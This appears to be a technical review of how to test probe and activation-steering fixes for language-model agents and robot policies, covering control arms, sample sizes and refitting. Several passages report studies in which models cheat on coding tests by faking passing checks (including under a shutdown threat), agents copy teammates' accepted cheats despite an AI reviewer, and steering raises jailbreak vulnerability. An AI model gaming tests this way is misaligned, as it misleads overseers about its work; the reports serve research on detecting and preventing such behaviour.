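Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack. A 1,000-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt supplies only about a thousandth of the average. Taking the highest score over short windows avoids this without training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. The findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, but even the better designs missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The probes score only users' requests. An agent's context also grows long, but much of it is tool output and the agent's own writing, and these probes might do better or worse on that text.

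*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applied probes to tool use. In 760 replayed episodes, the model GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool on 34% of the steps that needed one, and a probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. Because the episodes were replays, this result cannot show whether an agent would complete more tasks if it received the warnings.

### What steering does to single replies

Steering a language model usually changes more than the intended behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and refusal, on three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They used five steering strengths for each behaviour they could reliably control, and a separate model scored every reply on all 67. They tested pairs of a steered behaviour and another behaviour, and found a significant side effect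 in 33% to 50% of them, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour.

Developers sometimes check an edit by comparing its direction with the directions for other behaviours, assuming that dissimilar directions won't interfere. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric, which a symmetric similarity measure can't capture. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

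Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how an edit spreads to later layers and then applies a probe for each behaviour. Without steering the model, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. All of these results concern single replies. In an agent, a side effect such as shorter explanations would also change what the model reads at later steps, and these experiments cannot show what effect that would have.

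*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested whether steering still changes only the intended behavior when the inputs change. The study steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models largely kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests. But every steering method tested made them substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

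Another edit made the models rely more on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training, but it also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant or false information. That side effect could be serious for an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages, although Goyal and Daumé tested question answering, not agents.

Average effects can hide failures on particular inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the effect of steering varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours. Braun also cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. An agent makes many decisions in a run, so such reversals have more chances to affect the outcome.

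### A probe that predicted cheating but did not control it

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of whether a probe's direction can be used to stop cheating. It is a weak source because the site automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, and its main test used only 30 to 50 replies per condition from one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

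The prompt told the model that it had failed seven of its eight attempts at a coding problem and would be shut down if the last one failed. The model could cheat, for example by setting a variable that faked a successful check. A probe trained on the activations could tell cheating replies from honest ones within a condition, but subtracting the probe's direction while the model wrote did not reliably reduce cheating. On average, cheating changed by about zero when one model judged the replies and fell by 9 points when another did, and most of that fall came from a single condition.

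A different direction, taken from paired stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, did affect cheating. Steering towards the unauthorised side reduced it by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine conditions, although only one of the two judging models scored these results. The contrast may arise because the probe detected a sign of the decision to cheat, so removing that sign left the decision unchanged. The scenario resembles an agent's work, but each test was a single reply, so the model never ran code or received the result of cheating.

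### An edit to a working web agent

Steering along a probe's direction did work on an agent that operated live websites, at least for one action at a time. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that the page did not have.

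A probe predicted these invented actions before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for every recorded action, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%, and about half of the remaining errors would be ones the steering had introduced.

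These figures count actions, not completed tasks, and an action can be on the list without being useful. The risk of an invalid action also grows with the length of the run. If the agent would have made ten valid choices in a row without the edit, and the edit independently makes each one invalid with a probability of 7%, there is a 52% chance that at least one becomes invalid.

The edit also depended on how the prompt listed the available actions. Steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON to a numbered list. The actions were the same, so the direction must have captured something about the format as well as the tendency to invent actions.

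Aghzal and colleagues also showed that changing one action quickly makes a recording useless. They removed the agent's chosen action from the list at the first step and let the agent continue. At the next step, it chose the same action as in the original run in only 28% of cases, and the pages it saw shared only about half their words with the original ones.

### Rerunning an agent from every step

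Since a changed action soon leads somewhere new, the way to find out what an intervention does at a given step is to apply it there and let the agent finish. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did this for every step except the last of 1,864 runs, a procedure they call stepwise counterfactual evaluation:

1. The agent carries out a task without any intervention, and the benchmark scores the result.
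2. The researchers replay the run up to a chosen step, which restores both the context and the environment.
3. They intervene once and let the agent continue to the end.
4. They subtract the original score from the new one.
5. They repeat this for every other step and every type of intervention.

The procedure produced about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run. The interventions were messages in the agent's context, not activation edits. One prompted the agent to reflect on its goal, another contained a critique, a third supplied the next action from a stronger model, and the last contained advice based on past failures. The same procedure could test an activation edit, but these results do not show how one would perform.

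Intervening in successful runs lowered their average score on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. A message at a random step reduced the average by up to 0.14 for an agent built on Gemma and up to 0.32 for one built on Qwen. These runs scored 1 before the intervention, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. Some of the drop could be due to chance if the agents' choices were partly random, because a successful run might also fail when repeated without a message. Repeating runs from the same step without a message would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

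Li and colleagues found that the uncertainty measures that best detected failing AppWorld runs were not the ones that best identified the steps where a message would help. They computed 14 measures of the model's uncertainty at each step, and together these predicted which runs would fail with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the rank correlation between how well a measure detected failing runs and how well it identified helpful steps was −0.12 for the Gemma agent and −0.41 for the Qwen agent. The model's own estimate of whether its step was correct was the most consistent guide to when to intervene, although it was among the weakest failure detectors for Gemma. Even this estimate ranked the steps in an order that barely matched the measured gains.

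Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured gains. It intervened at most once per run and limited how many successful runs it disturbed. The monitor raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode of use, by about 1 to 26 points, with an average of 7.8. A strict limit on disturbing successful runs worked better than intervening more often, which agrees with the finding that robots benefit most when steering is used only on runs that look likely to fail.

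### Situations that only a group of agents creates

When agents work in teams, each agent's context also contains what its teammates wrote. Vaid's main experiments gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the code had passed automated tests. The table combines several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
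|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

If a developer tested an anti-cheating edit only on agents that worked alone, they would be trying to improve on the 7%. They would learn little about agents that can see an accepted cheat, even though the model and its instructions are the same.

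The last row is relevant to monitors because cheating continued even though the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual offline measure. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, but some agents cheated without one. In teams that began with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents (6%) with an empty record cheated.

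Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

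Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so these rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

Vaid also used a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was permitted, the model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the pattern fits the Gemma test, in which a direction for authorisation affected cheating. Vaid did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether suppressing the representation of permission would stop an agent from copying its teammates.

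## What should a test of a fix compare, and on which states?

A test of a fix should compare the edited policy with the original, with dummy and random versions of the edit, and with a simple alternative such as moving more slowly. Without these comparisons, a fall in collisions may only mean that the robot moves less. Every version should start from the same conditions, and the test has to include states that the edited policy reaches by its own actions.

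### Writing the claim down

The engineer should write down her claim before she runs anything, because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a measure that flatters the edit. Let H(π) be the probability that a rollout of policy π includes a harmful event, and C(π) the probability that it completes the task. If π is the original policy and π′ the edited one, the claim has two parts:

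H(π) − H(π′) ≥ a  and  C(π) − C(π′) ≤ b

Here a is the smallest reduction in harm worth having, and b is the largest loss of completed tasks she will accept. For the wiping arm, her claim might cover six named tables, with the arm starting within 5 centimetres of its usual position. Under those conditions, she might claim that the edited policy lowers the share of rollouts exceeding 10 newtons by at least 5 percentage points compared with the original, and raises the share of tables left dirty by at most 2 points.

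The claim also needs to specify a time horizon. Suppose the original arm wipes a table in 150 steps and the edited arm needs 300. In a 200-step rollout, the original would finish but the edited arm would get only two-thirds of the way through, so it would seem safer partly because it had wiped less. Letting both policies finish and counting harm per table avoids this.

The starting conditions can decide the result too. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce collisions in a team of eight simulated quadrotors. A classifier flags activations that resemble those before a crash, and a second network replaces them with a prediction of the activations closer to the crash, so the policy reacts as if the danger were nearer. Total collisions fell by nearly 90%. But the test switched off the simulator's randomness and used 2,600 set-ups chosen because the original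 policy collides in all of them. An edit can't raise the share of flights with a collision in such a sample, and almost any disturbance to the flight path might prevent a few.

The researchers left out the safe set-ups because their classifier was 99.3% accurate on safe trajectories, so the edit would rarely act there. Rare errors can still matter when safe set-ups are common. Suppose the original policy collides in 1% of all set-ups. Then for every 2,600 set-ups that end in a collision, 257,400 don't. If the edit caused a collision in 1% of those safe set-ups, it would add about 2,570 collisions, nearly as many as the 2,600 it could prevent at most. A claim about deployment needs a random sample of set-ups, including those the original policy handles well.

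### The comparison arms

Each arm of the test addresses a different explanation for an apparent gain.

| Arm | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Original policy | The conditions were easy, and harm would have been rare anyway |
| Editing machinery, no edit | Reconstruction error or extra delay changed the behaviour |
| Random direction of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have had the same effect |
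| Plain alternative | A lower speed or a simple rule would have done as well |
| The fix | (The arm under test) |

The machinery arm matters most when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, which stopped OpenVLA from completing tasks at most layers. It can also rule out the machinery as a cause, as when Das and colleagues inserted their autoencoder into their quadrotor policy without an edit. Some edits only add a difference to the original activations, so an edit of size zero leaves them unchanged. But the software still takes time to run, and a robot that decides 30 milliseconds later acts on older images. For the machinery arm of such a test, the engineer should therefore run all the software and discard its output.

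For the random arm, Jin and colleagues give a way to match the size of the edit. At each step they compute the activations h̃ that the real edit would produce from the current activations h, and measure how far apart the two are. They then move h the same distance along another direction v of length 1:

δ = ‖h̃ − h‖,  h′ = h − δv

Because δ is recomputed at every step, the random edit is strong exactly when the real one would be.

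Their experiments on lifting height show why this arm is needed. They amplified features of π0.5 to 1.5 times their normal strength and measured how high the robot lifted an object. One feature, selected for its timing, made the robot lift a milk carton higher than it did without an edit, but amplifying a random feature by the same factor worked about as well. With a bowl, another selected feature raised the lift by 0.9 centimetres over no edit and by 2.2 centimetres over a random feature. In a separate experiment, a feature picked at random raised the bowl by 6.1 centimetres, and all 30 trials succeeded. One random direction is therefore too few, since it may happen to have a large effect of its own. (Scaling two features by the same factor also doesn't make the edits equal in size, because one feature may be more active than the other.)

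A random control has to be run in the same kind of test as the claim it supports. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues steered a navigation policy towards writing out its reasoning before it moved. On 306 fixed decisions, the intended direction raised the share with written reasoning to 100%, while random directions never raised it above 3%. This is good evidence that the direction controls whether the policy writes out its reasoning. The paper reports no random edits on the real robot, so it doesn't establish that the direction explains the higher success rate there.

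A busy developer will care most about how a fix compares with a plain alternative. Das and colleagues compared activation editing with two alternatives that needed no access to activations, and their results are among the better ones for activation editing. Fine-tuning the whole policy for formation flying, with the same reward and training budget, lowered the formation error to 0.199, but only 89% of robots reached their goals safely. Editing activations gave an error of 0.086 and a success rate of 99.4%. For the speed-profile task, they also trained a network to add corrections to the motor commands. It lowered the speed error from 0.322 to 0.269 metres per second, but only 0.1% of the robots reached their goals. Both alternatives were learned, however, and a hand-written rule is often harder to beat. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, clipping the motor commands controlled a robot arm's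 lift height well. In a driving simulator, a simple emergency brake prevented far more collisions than an attention mask did.

### An invented example

Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes runs into shelves, and an engineer suppresses a feature that she believes makes it cut corners. She runs each version of the policy 1,000 times from the same starting conditions. She sets the plain alternative's speed so that its average matches the fixed policy's. The numbers here are invented.

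| Arm | Rollouts with a collision | Completed | Completed without a collision | Failed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 80 | 900 | 850 | 70 |
| Machinery, no edit | 76 | 895 | 847 | 77 |
| Random edits of equal size | 58 | 850 | 814 | 128 |
| Original policy, driven slower | 52 | 885 | 852 | 96 |
| The fix | 50 | 860 | 829 | 121 |

The fix prevents 30 of the original policy's 80 collisions (38%), but random edits prevent 22. At most about eight of the 30 can be credited to the chosen feature, and a difference of eight in 1,000 rollouts could easily be chance. The fixed robot also stops short without hitting anything in 121 rollouts, up from 70, which suggests that part of the gain comes from rollouts in which the robot never reached the shelves.

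Driving slower prevents 28 collisions and completes 25 more deliveries than the fix does. The fix does reduce collisions, and it would satisfy the engineer's written claim if her limit on lost completions were 50 per 1,000. She would still have little reason to deploy it and less reason to believe her account of the feature.

### From recorded states to supervised rollouts

Whole rollouts on a real robot are slow and can be dangerous, so it makes sense to start with cheaper tests.

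| Stage | What the engineer examines | Result that stops the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | The change in the next action | The action moves the wrong way, or changes as much in ordinary states as in hazardous ones |
| Increasing strength | The response from zero to beyond the planned strength | The response reverses or jumps close to the planned strength |
| States the edited policy reaches | What follows with the edit on and off | The edit makes outcomes worse in states that it helped to create |
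| Simulated consequences | Harm and completion over whole rollouts, in every arm | Either part of the written claim fails |
| Frozen poses on the real system | Commands computed from live sensors while the robot stays still | The response has the wrong sign or is far weaker than in simulation |
| Supervised rollouts | Harm and completion, with an independent safety limit | A harm that the earlier stages gave no reason to expect |

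The size of the change in action on recorded states is a poor reason to stop or continue testing a fix. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues blurred the past images stored by several navigation policies. Along a recorded route, blurring changed CorrectNav's actions substantially and AwareVLN's less. When the policies chose their own routes with 90% of the stored images blurred, CorrectNav's success rate fell from 56% to 36%, but AwareVLN's fell from 58% to 16%. CorrectNav apparently coped with altered decisions by using other inputs. A change in the wrong direction is a good reason to stop at this stage, and checking for one would have exposed the reversed motion features of π0.5. Whether the change is the right size is better judged in rollouts.

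In the second stage, she checks for unexpected effects at strengths between and beyond those she plans to use. In one of Jin and colleagues' bowl experiments, zeroing a feature lowered the maximum lift by 14 centimetres, while halving it lowered the lift by only 0.5. Amplifying it by half raised the lift by 0.9 centimetres, but doubling it raised the lift by only 0.6. Testing only zero and double strength would have missed both the small effect of halving the feature and the greater lift from amplifying it by half.

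The third stage relies on the simulator's ability to save its state. The engineer runs the edited policy, saves the state at a random step, and starts two continuations from there. In one, the edited policy chooses a single action and then the original policy takes over. In the other, the original policy acts throughout. The average difference in off-strip steps between the two is the advantage in the performance difference identity, measured, as the identity requires, on states the edited policy reaches. If the difference averages −0.01 off-strip steps per step over a 200-step wipe, the edit prevents about two off-strip steps per rollout. A third continuation, in which the edited policy acts to the end, shows whether keeping the edit on helps or hurts once the arm is in such a state. Li and colleagues reran language-model agents in much the same way, but started from the original agents'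 runs.

Simulated rollouts are the first stage that tests the claim itself. They can also distinguish versions of a fix that look alike before they are run. Lee attached the force summary described earlier to π0, a larger model than the one used on the robot, and simulated a press in which the suction cup never seals. The original π0 never stopped. It stopped in five of six episodes when the summary was attached to the input for the robot's state, but in none when the summary was attached at the action token.

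Testing in frozen poses adds real cameras and real sensor noise without the risk of a hard press. In Lee's tests at this stage, the force sensor's zero point drifted by about 1 newton within a day, so Lee reset it before each session. Without the reset, a fix with a threshold of 10 newtons would act at 9 or 11.

In supervised rollouts, a separate safety system must be able to stop the robot, as one did in Lee's trials. A run that this system stops should count as a harm, because discarding it as an incomplete trial would remove the events the engineer is trying to measure.

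Every stage must also test the same edited policy. Otherwise a good result on the robot can't confirm the offline explanation, which was the problem with Lee's study. If the engineer changes the edit after a failed stage, she should start again from the first stage, though the early stages may take only minutes to repeat. If a control arm matches the fix in simulation, the fix may still be usable, but she should drop her claim about the feature and consider deploying the plain alternative.

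### Refitting the edit on the states it produces

Most probes and steering directions come from rollouts of the original policy. With the edit applied, the robot visits different states, where the probe may be less accurate. Miao and colleagues tracked activations during steered rollouts and found that in successful rollouts they stayed close to the path of earlier successes. In rollouts that failed despite steering, the activations either kept only part of the shift or drifted back to the path of unsteered failures. If an edit is fitted only to unsteered rollouts, its training data contains no examples of that drift.

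The remedy follows DAgger. For an edit that keeps the wiping arm's force below a limit, the engineer would:

1. Run the edited policy and record the activations that reach the probe, before the edit changes them.
2. Label each moment with the reading from the force sensor.
3. Add these moments to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the probe, and recompute the steering direction and the threshold from the combined data.
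5. Run the policy with the new edit from fresh starting positions.

The sensor provides the labels, so the engineer doesn't need the expert that ordinary DAgger requires. A direction computed from successes and failures needs new outcome labels, and a named feature needs someone to check that the name still fits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe's typical error is 0.8 newtons on the original policy's states. The error rises to 2.9 newtons on the first rollouts with the edit on. With a limit of 10 newtons, a reading that is 2.9 newtons too low lets the arm press with almost 13. After one refit the error on fresh rollouts is 1.4 newtons, and after another it is 0.9. The engineer can stop here if the harm rate has also levelled off, because the probe is now nearly as accurate on the states the edit produces as it was on the original ones. She has to measure each error before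 adding the new states to the training data, or the error will look too small.

She should give up on the edit if the error stays high however many states she adds, since the activations may no longer contain a readable estimate of force in those states. She should also give up if each refit moves the arm into new states where the probe fails again. It helps to set a maximum number of rounds in advance. As in DAgger, she keeps the version that did best in validation. She then tests it on starting positions that no round has used, because the best validation score among several versions is partly due to luck.

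DAgger's guarantee applies more readily to probes than to whole policies. It requires a strongly convex loss, which a linear probe has when it is fitted by squared error with a penalty on large weights. With enough data per round and enough rounds, at least one of the probes will be nearly as accurate on the states its own edit produces as the best single linear probe is on all the collected states. The guarantee covers only the probe's error, so the engineer still has to count scratches on the table.

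Refitting also can't create behaviour that the policy lacks. Lee found that none of the trained policies responded strongly to the first instant of contact, and suggested using DAgger to train the policy itself to imitate an expert that descends until it detects contact.

### Successes that include collisions

A rollout can succeed and still do harm. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured how often this happens with policies that guide a simulated robot through a building from written directions. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, counts a contact whenever the edge of the walkable floor stops a forward step early.

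Simulators can handle such a step in two ways. With sliding, the usual setting, a robot that drives into a wall at an angle moves along the wall. With blocking, the robot stays where it is. Pham and colleagues ran six published policies on the same 1,839 routes under both settings. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Success without contact, sliding |
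|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 12.9% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate with sliding but ranks fourth when contact disqualifies a success. Sliding hides the effect of collisions by turning them into progress. Depending on the policy, 44% to 91% of the successes that included contact became failures when blocking replaced sliding, compared with 11% to 42% of those without contact. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which setting they used, so readers can rarely account for this effect.

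The method of detecting contact also matters. Some software infers a collision only when the robot fails to move, so it misses contact when the robot slides. With sliding on, this method classified 78% to 88% of the episodes with contact as contact-free. For ETP-R1, it would have put the share of successes with contact at 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

VLN-SAFE measures how often contact occurs, but not force, speed or damage, so brushing a wall counts the same as a hard crash. The robot is the only thing that moves in its buildings.

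### One fix, several verdicts

Pham and colleagues also tested a guard that stops risky forward steps, turns the robot towards a clear path and hands control back to the policy. It uses a depth camera and a record of where the robot has already got stuck. It doesn't read the policy's internals, so it isn't an interpretability fix, but it would make a good simple alternative to one. Its results depend heavily on which outcomes are counted.

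With sliding on, the guard raised ETP-R1's rate of success without any contact from 37.7% to 50.1% of all episodes. The overall success rate went from 64.6% to 63.8%, a difference within the range of chance, so a test that compared only success rates would have missed the guard's effect.

With blocking, steps spent in collision fell from 18.1 to 3.2 per episode, while the number of separate collisions stayed at about 2.6. The guard broke long presses against a wall into short contacts. Whether this is safer depends on the hazard. Total contact time probably matters most for a motor pushing against a door, but each separate impact matters most for a person in a corridor.

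Simpler versions of the guard show what each part contributes.

| ETP-R1, blocking | Success | Success without contact |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Stuck-position rule only | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Depth camera only | 52.9% | 39.2% |
| Full guard | 57.4% | 39.2% |

The stuck-position rule avoids repeating a step that has already failed. It accounts for all of the gain in success but none of the gain in clean success. A developer who judged the guard by success rate would therefore have removed the camera, which is the part that prevents first contacts.

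Pham and colleagues also took care to judge the guard by a quantity it does not control. The rule against repeated steps eliminates their usual sign of a stuck robot by definition, so they counted episodes in which the robot moved less than half a metre over 40 actions. The share of such episodes fell from 29% to 15%. An engineer who steers on a probe's force estimate should likewise judge the result with a force sensor, because the edit can make the probe read 10 newtons regardless of the force the arm applies.

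A monitor that reads activations has to predict collisions better than a depth camera to be worth its complexity. In their comparison of warning signals on these routes, the depth camera predicted a collision within the next three steps with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while signals from the policies' action scores reached 0.30 to 0.67. They didn't test hidden activations, which might do better.

### Safety scores that reward standing still

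Counting only harm creates the opposite problem, because a robot that barely moves, like the driving planner LAW, rarely hits anything. A test can reveal this by also reporting how many robots failed without a collision, as in the warehouse table, and how long each robot was immobile.

A reduction in one kind of harm can hide an increase in another. Das and colleagues also tried a version in which the second network could add to the chosen features at each step but not multiply them. Surveillance cameras detected the quadrotors 1,261 times per episode, close to the full method's 1,151, but only 45.8% of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 96.5% under the full method. Judged only by camera detections, the edit's target, the two versions would have looked almost equally good.

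The definition of success also needs checking. When Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, π0.5 still completed the old task in 69.5% of simulated rollouts and the requested one in only 11.5%. A benchmark that still checked for the old object would have reported a 69.5% success rate. If the requested object is the safe one, as with the banana and the metal fork, picking up the wrong object is itself harmful.

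### Disturbed starts and the length of an edit

Rollouts from ordinary starting positions may rarely test whether an edit has damaged the policy's ability to recover. The invented arm that made half as many mistakes but never brought the sponge back would finish most of its rollouts perfectly. The engineer can expose the fault quickly by starting 100 rollouts of each policy with the sponge already off its strip. The original arm would bring it back within about five steps, while the edited arm would still have it off the strip at step 50.

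Useful disturbances include moving the sponge a few centimetres, nudging the arm halfway through a wipe, and restarting from states that the edited policy reached shortly before a failure. For each disturbance, the engineer records the share of rollouts that recover, how long they take, and the peak force during recovery. She should report these results separately from the main harm rate, because she chose how often the disturbances occur. If half of her test rollouts start with a displaced sponge but only one in 100 does in a real kitchen, a pooled average would not reflect the harm rate in use.

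The length of an edit needs its own test. Jin and colleagues found that zeroing a feature of π0.5 for a whole rollout did far more damage on average than zeroing it briefly, but the worst moment to zero it differed between tasks. In one task, success was 60% when they zeroed the feature for the last 30 steps and 7% when they zeroed it for 30 earlier steps. In another, success was 33% with the late edit and 80% with the earlier one. The differences are large, but each figure comes from only 15 rollouts.

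The engineer could therefore switch the edit on at random points for 1, 10 or 30 steps, as well as for the whole task, and keep recording after switching it off. A brief false alarm from the probe should do little damage if the arm soon returns to its usual path, but can spoil the rest of the wipe if it doesn't. The longest test should last as long as the longest job the arm will do in use, since an edit that is harmless over one table may slowly push the sponge off course over ten.

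## How much closed-loop testing is enough, and can recorded data replace it?

Showing that a fix halves a rare harm usually takes thousands of rollouts. Recorded data can replace them only if the fix changes very few actions. Simulators and learned world models often rank policies well, but their errors can be larger than the safety gain a developer hopes to show. A team with a few dozen real trials can still rule out frequent failures, and it can avoid misleadingly good results by hiding the final test from whoever tunes the fix.

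### Counting rollouts

Suppose the edited arm wipes n tables without scratching any. If its true scratch rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n.

| Rollouts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

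*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often test robot arms on hardware for only 10 to 60 trials. An arm that scratches the table in one of every 25 trials could still complete 60 trials without scratching it.

Comparing two policies takes far more. If each policy runs from its own random starting conditions, the number of rollouts per policy is roughly

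n ≈ 7.85 × V / D²

D is the difference in harm rates that the engineer wants to detect. V is p(1 − p) for the original policy plus the same quantity for the edited one, where p is each policy's harm rate. The constant 7.85 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size D. For a fall from 2% to 1%, V is 0.0295 and D is 0.01, so each policy needs about 2,300 rollouts. For a fall from 20% to 10%, each needs about 200.

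Other parts of the engineer's claim can take more rollouts to test. If both policies finish 90% of tables, she needs about 3,500 rollouts of each to rule out a 2-point drop in the completion rate. Showing that the improvement depends on the chosen feature can take even more. In the invented warehouse example, the fix had 50 collisions per 1,000 rollouts and random edits had 58. Detecting that difference would take about 12,500 rollouts of each, so she could learn that her fix works long before she learned whether her explanation is right.

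### Why pairing helps less once trajectories diverge

Starting both policies from the same conditions reduces the number of rollouts needed. Suppose the fix prevents a scratch in 1.5% of pairs and causes one in 0.5%. The harm rate still falls by 1 percentage point, but V drops to about 0.02, the share of pairs with different outcomes. The engineer needs about 1,570 pairs, or 3,140 rollouts instead of 4,600. If the fix prevented scratches in 1% of pairs and caused none, about 785 pairs would be enough.

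The saving depends on how closely the two outcomes move together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula

Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − (2/n) × Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of the two policies from the same random seed. In the example with 1,570 pairs, their correlation is about 0.34. If it fell to zero, the engineer would again need about 2,300 pairs, and a negative correlation would make pairing worse than independent runs.

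Sharma compared tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. With 44 runs, the paired analysis detected a fall in wealth inequality that the unpaired analysis could not distinguish from zero.

A robot's two rollouts may have much less in common. If the edited arm presses more lightly at step 40 and the sponge slips, the original arm's rollout is little help in predicting the edited arm's next 160 steps. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) started different policies from the same states in simulated 500-step running and walking tasks, then compared how far a learned model mispredicted each policy's total reward. The correlations between these errors averaged 0.007 and 0.090, and pairing changed the standard deviation by less than 3%. On the walking task, the correlation was smaller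 when the policies visited less similar states. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns prediction errors rather than failures.

*DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams, explains that shared randomness helps when the change to a policy is small and the trajectories stay similar. An edit that rarely takes effect fits this description better than one that shifts every command.

Random events can also differ between paired runs. If a simulator draws its random numbers in sequence, one extra action by the edited policy can change every later draw. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this by tying each draw to an event, such as the second lookup of a particular customer record. Both agents then get the same fault at that lookup, even if one reaches it later. The fault's effect may still depend on their earlier actions. On real hardware, the engineer can match the starting position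 but not every chance event that follows. She should therefore run a small pilot and count the pairs with different outcomes before deciding how many pairs to run.

### Stopping early

An engineer who checks an ordinary test after every ten rollouts and stops at the first significant result will report too many false gains. Snyder and colleagues use a test that remains valid at any stopping time. It works like a bet that starts with 1 unit of money. After each pair, the bettor's money changes by the factor

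1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With a stake of 0.5, eight successes by the new policy in pairs where the old one failed are enough, provided that the opposite never happens.

Snyder and colleagues found that early stopping required up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed size, using data from more than 4,500 hardware rollouts and 2,000 simulated ones. Scores that give partial credit distinguished policies faster than success-or-failure scores. Early stopping will help less with rare harms. In the paired example, only one pair in 50 has different outcomes, so the engineer would need about 400 pairs to find eight that differ. She could learn something from every wipe by measuring peak force, but she would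 still have to count scratches because a lower average peak doesn't guarantee fewer of them.

### Reweighting recorded rollouts

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how a new policy would perform from rollouts of an old one. Each recorded rollout gets a weight equal to the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's:

w = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

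Here π is the original policy, π′ the edited one, and aₜ the action recorded in state sₜ. If h is 1 for a rollout with a scratch and 0 otherwise, the average of w × h estimates the edited policy's scratch rate. The estimate is correct on average if the original policy has some chance of taking every action that the edited one might take. Because w covers the whole rollout, the estimate accounts for how the edit changes which states the policy visits, unlike a score on single recorded states.

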